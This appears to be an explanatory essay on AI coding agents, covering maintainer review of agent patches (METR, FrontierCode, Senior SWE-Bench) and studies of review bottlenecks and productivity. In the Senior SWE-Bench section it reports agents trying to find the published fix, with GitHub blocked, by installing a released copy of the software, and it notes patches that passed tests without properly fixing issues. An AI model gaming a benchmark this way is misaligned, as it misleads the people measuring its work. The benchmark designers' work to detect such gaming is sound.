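| Add a last-order column | Effects on other code | The patch takes a minute to read, but another program may read the spreadsheet by column position |
| Make the export fast | Running cost | Someone has to run both versions on realistic data, measure time and memory, and compare the files |
| Let other teams add formats | Fit with the project's structure | The reviewer has to try a format that isn't in the patch, or ask the teams what they need |

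Reviewers also have to separate faults from preferences. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a talk about the benchmark, lead researcher Henry Ehrenberg says it is fair to fail a patch for any of three reasons: it doesn't do what was requested, it ignores an established practice that affects how the software works, or it breaks a general rule that has no defensible alternative. Inventing a new login system for one page would break an established practice. Letting a single request return 20 million items would break a general rule, even if nobody had mentioned a limit. Naming a folder `stages` instead of `steps` is not a fault. By this standard, an export that crashes the server is unacceptable whether or not the developer mentioned memory.

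### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were trying to fix 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes to real Python projects with automatic tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving the main reason. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

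The reviewers also assessed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated them 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement with the original decisions was probably about finishing touches.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. The agents passed the tests on roughly 56% of the issues, and maintainers would have merged their patches on roughly 21%, or about 31% after the adjustment.

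The adjustment is sensible but imperfect. If the maintainers recognized some human patches as code already in their project, they may have accepted too many, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. But there is little sign that the tests rejected good code. When maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only one of the 27 issues involved.

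The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so the differences could reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some patches were rejected because they didn't fix the problem, or fixed it but broke something else, and the tests had missed this. Others were rejected for code quality, including wordy code and disregard for the project's conventions.

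The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

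This study can't settle whether the gap was growing. The adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

METR is more confident that test scores overstate the length of task an agent can finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That length fell to about 8 minutes when success was judged by the maintainers' decisions instead. Both numbers are rough because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths.

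These results measure how often an agent's first draft was ready to merge, which is a harder standard than most human contributors face. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person whose patch ignores a convention gets a review comment and fixes it. METR says that it isn't claiming a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems.

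In other ways the study favored the agents. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the agents had few chances to design a bad interface or misplace an abstraction. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

### Larger changes and the work left to do

An earlier study shows how much that last allowance may matter. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two mature projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines, far more than in the 2026 study.

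The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and considered none of them ready to merge. Every patch had at least three of these five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
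| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed, so the exact percentages mean little. But all four lacked adequate tests, which would not have counted against them in the 2026 study. So maintainers applying their usual standards might have accepted even fewer of the later models' patches.

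METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to get one of the 15 patches ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original tasks took. The estimates are rough, and they came from METR's staff, who knew the code less well than its maintainers. Still, they suggest the patches were closer to mergeable than "none out of 15" implies. A developer could describe most of the problems, such as a missing page of documentation, in a sentence.

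Recognizing other problems requires knowing the project. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version first checked the type of every argument, while the human version did not. Those checks would be good practice in some projects, but in a library whose callers have already checked the arguments, they add unnecessary code and slow every call.

### FrontierCode

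Paying maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive, so some companies have tried to write the maintainers' standards down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 original tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

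The grading covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, build and style checks, the agent's own tests, the scope of the change, and code quality. Ordinary tests cover much of this. The graders check the agent's tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail. A limit on changed files or lines catches unnecessary edits, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The maintainers also tried to cheat their own grading with deliberately bad solutions, and wrote unusual but valid ones to see whether the grading wrongly rejected them.

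Some requirements are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge without them. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements that it meets. Suppose two attempts meet every blocker and score 0.9 and 0.6, while a third misses one and scores zero. The average score is 0.5, although two of the three were mergeable. A model's score is therefore usually lower than the share of its patches that a maintainer would accept.

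One task was to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if the team later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, each long warning will be split between the file and the error output. No test of current behavior could detect this. It is a design fault, but a reviewer could get it fixed with one comment, so a score of zero seems harsh.

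Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger changes and more tasks about performance and security. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding every place where a bug occurs. An agent that corrected the daylight-saving error in the spreadsheet exporter but left it in the XML exporter would fail such a requirement. Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%.

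An agent with a perfect score would have produced better work than people originally merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own change, often because reviewers found edge cases that the project had missed. In one case, an automated check found a security hole in the merged human code.

Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Cognition tests Claude models inside Devin, and Cognition's *Research* page lists its own coding models. The tasks are private, which keeps models from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition, so it isn't independent confirmation. However, Cognition did publish a poor result for its own model, SWE-2, which fell from third of eight on version 1.1 (50.0%)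 to sixth on version 2.0 (23.9%).

### Senior SWE-Bench

Snorkel AI built Senior SWE-Bench with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from changes to 12 open-source projects, mostly made by developers who had long worked on the code. The requests are short and informal, like messages from a colleague. One sample bug report is 549 characters long, while a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, is 5,888.

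A vague request allows many good solutions, so it is hard to write tests in advance. For new features, Snorkel AI has an agent read each patch and write tests to suit it, following an expert's instructions about what to check. If one solution keeps its files in `steps` and another in `phases`, both can pass. Before using a task, the researchers confirm that this process accepts the expert's solution three times out of three and rejects an empty patch every time.

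Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then compare the patch with the expert's solution and the surrounding code. A patch needs an average above 2 out of 5 for its quality and for how well it follows the project's practices. Ehrenberg compares this to requiring better than a D. The patch is also checked for bloat and against a list of requirements specific to the task.

Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it gains from demand for harder tests. But half of its tasks are public, so anyone can inspect them. A drawback of this openness is that some agents tried to find the published fix. Even with GitHub blocked, an agent could still install a released copy of the software and take the code from it. The private tasks help Snorkel AI notice if models start doing suspiciously well on the public ones.

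### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard gives each model two scores: the share of attempts that were correct, and the share that were correct and also passed the quality checks. The table shows the November 2026 figures for two families of models, from oldest to newest. The last column is the second score divided by the first.

| Model | Correct | Correct and good enough | Share of correct solutions that were good enough |
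|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

The newest models in both families produce acceptable code about twice as often as the oldest ones here. Their correct solutions are also much more likely to pass the quality checks, although nearly all of that improvement had come by GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. Later models are correct more often, but their correct code passes the checks at about the same rate. For OpenAI's models, the gap between how often code is correct and how often it is acceptable has barely changed, from 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 23 for GPT-6 Astra.

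Small differences in this table aren't reliable. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.1% in July and 34.7% in November, and Grok 4.5 rose by about the same amount, so changes to the benchmark or its settings can apparently move a score by about six points. The rise from 17% or 18% to nearly 40% is too large to explain that way.

FrontierCode's scores have risen too. On its original 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% at launch, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports 29.3% for Fable 5 soon afterwards. Neither benchmark repeats METR's comparison, though, because language models do much of the quality grading and human patches aren't scored under the same rules. If maintainers reject a third of merged human code, some of the remaining gap is probably disagreement about what counts as good code.

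The public half of Senior SWE-Bench also gives a success rate for each task, counting only solutions that passed every check. These rates average about 11%, so they probably come from older models than the current leaders. Among the five performance tasks, agents succeeded 89% of the time on a database-query task, 11% on another and never on the other three. Success rates averaged 12% on the 24 feature tasks and 5% on the 20 bug fixes. Five tasks are too few to rank performance work against the rest, but the 89% rate fits the evidence that agents are good at fixing inefficient queries.

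In July, about half of the tasks had a success rate of zero. On most of those, at least one agent wrote code that passed the basic behavior checks but fell short on something else. Snorkel AI also wrote a version of each task with hints that didn't give away the solution, and agents solved all but about five of these. The hints may have supplied technical ideas as well as facts about the project, so the result can't show which the agents lacked. Either way, a developer who already knows what a reviewer will object to should put it in the request.

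## When review and rework cancel the time saved

A coding agent saves time only if it cuts more hours from writing code than people spend instructing it and checking, reviewing and reworking its output. It usually does so on boilerplate, but on design-sensitive work the extra hours can cancel the saving. In a study of 655 firms, two Harvard economists found that agents raised the number of pull requests by 36% but finished work by only about 14%, a gap they attribute to a bottleneck in code review. The large studies don't separate boilerplate from harder work, so the link to the type of task is an inference.

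### Counting everyone's hours

A developer who uses an agent writes less code, but the change still needs other work, and some of that falls to other people. The total is

time with an agent = instructing + author's checking + review + (chance of rework × length of rework)

In this section, "author" means the developer who submits the change, "review" means the time colleagues spend reviewing it, and "rework" means the time spent correcting it after review or merging. If one change in ten needs an hour of rework, rework averages six minutes per change. The agent's running time doesn't count as long as the developer can do something else in the meantime.

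The table applies this to two requests from the customer export. The hours are invented, but they show how the parts add up.

| Hours | New column, by hand | New column, with an agent | Format interface, by hand | Format interface, with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, or instructing the agent | 1.9 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Author's checking | Included above | 0.25 | Included above | 1.5 |
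| Review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rework | 10% of 1 = 0.1 | 10% of 1 = 0.1 | 25% of 3 = 0.75 | 50% of 3 = 1.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.1 | 4.75 | 5.0 |

The agent more than halves the time for the new column, because review and rework take no longer than they would by hand. Even if every such change needed the hour of rework, the total would be 2 hours, still less than the 2.5 hours it takes by hand.

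The agent writes the interface quickly too, but then the author spends an hour and a half working out how its code handles missing values and half-written files. The reviewer takes longer because the author can't explain every choice. The design also needs rework twice as often, so the team loses a quarter of an hour overall.

That result depends heavily on the chance of rework. The two methods take the same time when that chance is about 42%, and the agent saves time when it is lower. A round of rework takes three hours, so spending an extra half hour settling the open choices with the other teams saves time overall if it lowers the chance of rework by more than 17 percentage points.

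The author may not notice the loss. They spend two hours on the interface before submitting it instead of three, which feels like a saving. The reviewer spends an extra half hour, and the additional rework takes 45 minutes on average, perhaps weeks later and perhaps done by someone else. This may be one reason developers overestimate how much time agents save.

Using an agent to speed up a slow export may or may not save time. Building a realistic timing test might take two hours, but a developer optimizing by hand would need the same test. The comparison should therefore include only the extra checks that the agent's work requires, such as looking for shortcuts or for records the faster version leaves out.

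### How a queue for two reviewers delays everyone

Changes also wait between these steps. Suppose only two senior developers know the export code well enough to approve changes to it, and together they can review 10 changes a day. The team submits 8 a day on average, but some days bring more, and some changes take longer to review, so a queue forms from time to time. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, which treats the two reviewers as one, the average time in days from submission to approval is

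1 / (changes they can review per day − changes submitted per day)

At 8 changes a day, the wait is half a day. If agents raise submissions to 9.5 a day, it becomes two days, so 19% more changes make the wait four times as long. At 11 changes a day, the reviewers never catch up, and the queue grows by one change every working day, so it is 20 changes longer after four weeks.

Developers who write their code by hand wait in the same review queue. The patch that adds the new column took about an hour to write, but it may wait two days behind the interface patch. In the meantime, its author starts something else and has to remember the details when the comments arrive. Someone else may also edit the same file, so that the patch no longer applies cleanly and has to be tested again.

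Slower reviews lengthen the queue because each reviewer gets through fewer changes. A reviewer with six hours a day can handle six of the handwritten interface changes in the table, but only four of the agent's. An engineer quoted by LeadDev said, "A system's throughput is set by its slowest stage." When that stage is review, writing code faster only adds to the changes waiting for it.

Many projects depend on very few reviewers. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analyzed 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories and found that one person gave 40% of the approvals in a typical repository. The busiest reviewer was handling 47% more code than in 2022, but the comparison can't show how much of that increase came from agents. Reviewsaur also sells a code review tool, so it benefits if people worry about reviewer workload.

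### Pull requests and finished work at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed software work through to finished tasks, whereas many studies of AI coding tools measure only how much code developers produce. Its data came from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to track their engineers' work. The figures below are from the paper's November 14, 2026 revision, as reported by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The revision covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers between January 2021 and August 2026, including GitHub activity, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

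The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that hadn't adopted yet. Comparing changes over the same months removes trends that affected everyone, as in the study of projects that adopted Cursor. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

The method assumes that, without agents, early adopters would have changed in the same way as the other firms. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because buying new software involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and how long these take varies a lot between firms for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But the assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to tighten their review rules in the month they adopted agents.

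| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

In the August version of the paper, Chen and Stratton also reported that reviewers asked for corrections to a larger share of changes after firms adopted agents.

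A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, so resolved issues are a much better measure of finished work than lines of code. The rise in resolved issues is the least certain result in the table. Chen and Stratton call it borderline, and the August version of their paper found no significant rise. If the result holds, firms needed about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue.

A longer wait for review doesn't by itself reduce the amount of finished work. If reviewers approve ten changes a day, the team finishes ten a day whether each one waited an hour or a week. Review limits output when reviewers run out of hours, or when they send back so many changes that each finished task takes several reviews. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%, which is consistent with both problems. Total labor on the two would still have fallen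 if review had made up less than about a third of it beforehand.

Firms can't fix this quickly by hiring. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee takes months to learn it.

Woodruff argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim a few days later after reading the study. In the study, reviews took longer and included more comments, and bug reports didn't rise. Woodruff concludes that the gap between code and finished work exists mostly because reviewers are doing their job. That is a reasonable reading, but some of the extra pull requests may instead have been for things nobody needed much.

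The study has other limits. Companies that pay for a service like Jellyfish may be better organized than most. The number of bug reports may not reflect how serious the bugs were, and the study has no data on outages. Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm, so their averages include engineers who barely used the agents, and the effect on regular users was probably larger. Counting resolved issues would also understate the gain if tasks had grown. For the August version, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

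### METR's trials of developers' time

METR measured working time directly in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed their own tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools have changed greatly since then, but people still cite the result as evidence that AI slows developers down.

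In February, METR (2026) reported on the follow-up trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result rules out a small slowdown, but both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. Those who did take part often held back tasks. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

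Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, or 47% less. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is zero.

Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

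These trials also recorded how long each developer took to complete a task, so they presumably left out most of the time other people spent reviewing it. For the format interface, such a trial would record the author's time falling from three hours to two before submission, but not the reviewer's extra half hour or any rework months later. A trial could therefore accurately find that agents save developers time even when the team as a whole saves none.

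### Doubled pull requests and a smaller rise in releases

One company got far more changes through review than Chen and Stratton's results would suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

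At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own adoption and use of AI. They can't tell how much of the rest came from AI, because AI reached the whole company at once.

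The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. If agents had been adding a lot of broken code to the company's codebase, at least one of these measures should have shown it.

But people weren't reviewing any faster. The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped by moving much of the work to automated reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. When the same author submitted both AI-written and other changes in a month, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for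 size.

A low reversal rate is good evidence that patches aren't causing serious breakage, but weak evidence that they are well designed. Few teams would reverse a patch because it contains a second copy of the date rule, or because its interface discards the exact time of an order. They would work around the problem, and the time they spent doing so would look like ordinary development. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

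At Chen and Stratton's firms, review became slower and more detailed, while at this company human review became thinner. The company's target may explain the difference, since it counted only merged changes. But agents may not be the cause of thin reviews in general. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared 669 developers in 103 repositories that had adopted agents with 228 developers in repositories that hadn't. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

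The company's results also don't show how much useful software the extra pull requests produced. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the Harvard study, makes the sensible point that faster coding matters only if more useful features reach customers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring that. They found that coding activity rose by 40%, 140% and 180% with successive generations of AI tools, but software releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately and total usage didn't increase at all. Usage is a demanding test because people have limited time for apps, however many developers release.

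Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI can substitute for the human parts of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, AI and human effort would have to come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at a very high value either could replace the other. A standard formula shows what 0.25 means. If *A* is the amount of work that AI speeds up, *H* is the human work, and both count equally, then

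output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, while *H* stays the same raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited *A* would raise it to only 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the researchers' own model has several stages, but the calculation shows how a large increase in code can lead to a modest increase in releases.

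This supports Chen and Stratton's account and doesn't contradict the results of He and colleagues, who counted changes at an earlier stage. The limit also depends on which parts of the work still need people. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to relieve the later bottlenecks too.

### Whether AI reviewers can clear the queue

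If review is the bottleneck, having AI do it could greatly increase software output. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Yet people still did most of the reviewing at the firms in their study, even though 79.1% of those firms had adopted AI review tools.

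For their paper *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers there had wide access to AI, and 82% had used it to review code. Of those who answered, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made their reviews faster.

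Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much reviewers used AI or saw its comments, but none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

This doesn't show that AI review fails, because reviewers with the most work have the most reason to try it. One interviewee had built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. AI might have helped these reviewers a great deal and still left them busier than colleagues who never needed it. A fair test would assign AI review at random and measure how long changes waited.

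Such a test should also count the time people spend on the AI's comments. In the same survey, 89% of people who had seen AI comments on a pull request said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cihan and coauthors in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), however, cites a study in which AI assistance reduced the mental effort of reviewing and helped reviewers understand the code.

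*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports similar problems across many companies, based on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in people seeing review as a problem that needs a product. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More said review had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%).

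Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent that misinterpreted "last order" when it wrote the column may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the code. A separate model with its own instructions might catch the mistake, but neither could check the code against what the accounting team needs next year if nobody has written that down. Human reviewers often lack this information too, as only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's architecture.

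AI review could still make the agent faster than working by hand in a close case. Suppose it finds the small mistakes in the format interface and cuts the human review from 1.5 hours to 1. The agent's total falls from 5 hours to 4.5, which is less than the 4.75 hours the work takes by hand. If the author then spends half an hour sorting through the AI's comments, the total returns to 5 hours.

Developers in Newman and colleagues' study generally thought it helped more to change what reaches the reviewer. They preferred strategies such as moving work back to authors and having the organization support review properly, for example by writing down unwritten rules for AI tools to use. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their changes through AI review before submitting them. The author then deals with the false alarms, and the two senior developers see a cleaner patch. This fits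 another survey finding, that authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before AI (49% of respondents reported an increase and 26% a decrease).

### Whether harder work causes the delay

Nobody has yet shown across whole firms that agents save time on boilerplate and lose it on design. Chen and Stratton, He and colleagues, and Demirer and colleagues all group boilerplate and design work together. A long review queue could be due to the volume of code alone, because someone has to approve even perfect boilerplate.

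Two findings suggest that volume isn't the whole explanation. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, active review took 58.5% longer per change, although lines per pull request rose by only about 6%, judging from the totals. Reviewers also left more comments. Harder or worse code would lengthen review and draw more comments. But if "active review" includes time when a busy reviewer had put the change aside, volume could also account for some of the extra time.

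At the company that doubled its pull requests, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, according to He and colleagues. In older repositories, the rise was about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Older code tends to have more unwritten rules, and Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI misses important context more often in such code. However, the newer repositories used more modern technology, which may suit agents better for other reasons.

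The second clue seems to suggest the opposite. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Maintenance, such as updating outside libraries and adding tests, grew only at the overall rate. If agents helped mainly with boilerplate, we might expect maintenance to have grown most. But these categories come from titles and labels, and they don't separate boilerplate from design. For example, the last-order column and the format interface would both count as features.

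The best evidence for the link is still indirect. Maintainers reject many patches for reasons that tests don't catch, and developers report the largest gains on familiar work. A team could test the link by labeling its next 50 changes as boilerplate, performance or design before anyone starts, and choosing at random which ones to do with an agent. It would then record the hours everyone spends on each change, including corrections over the following three months.
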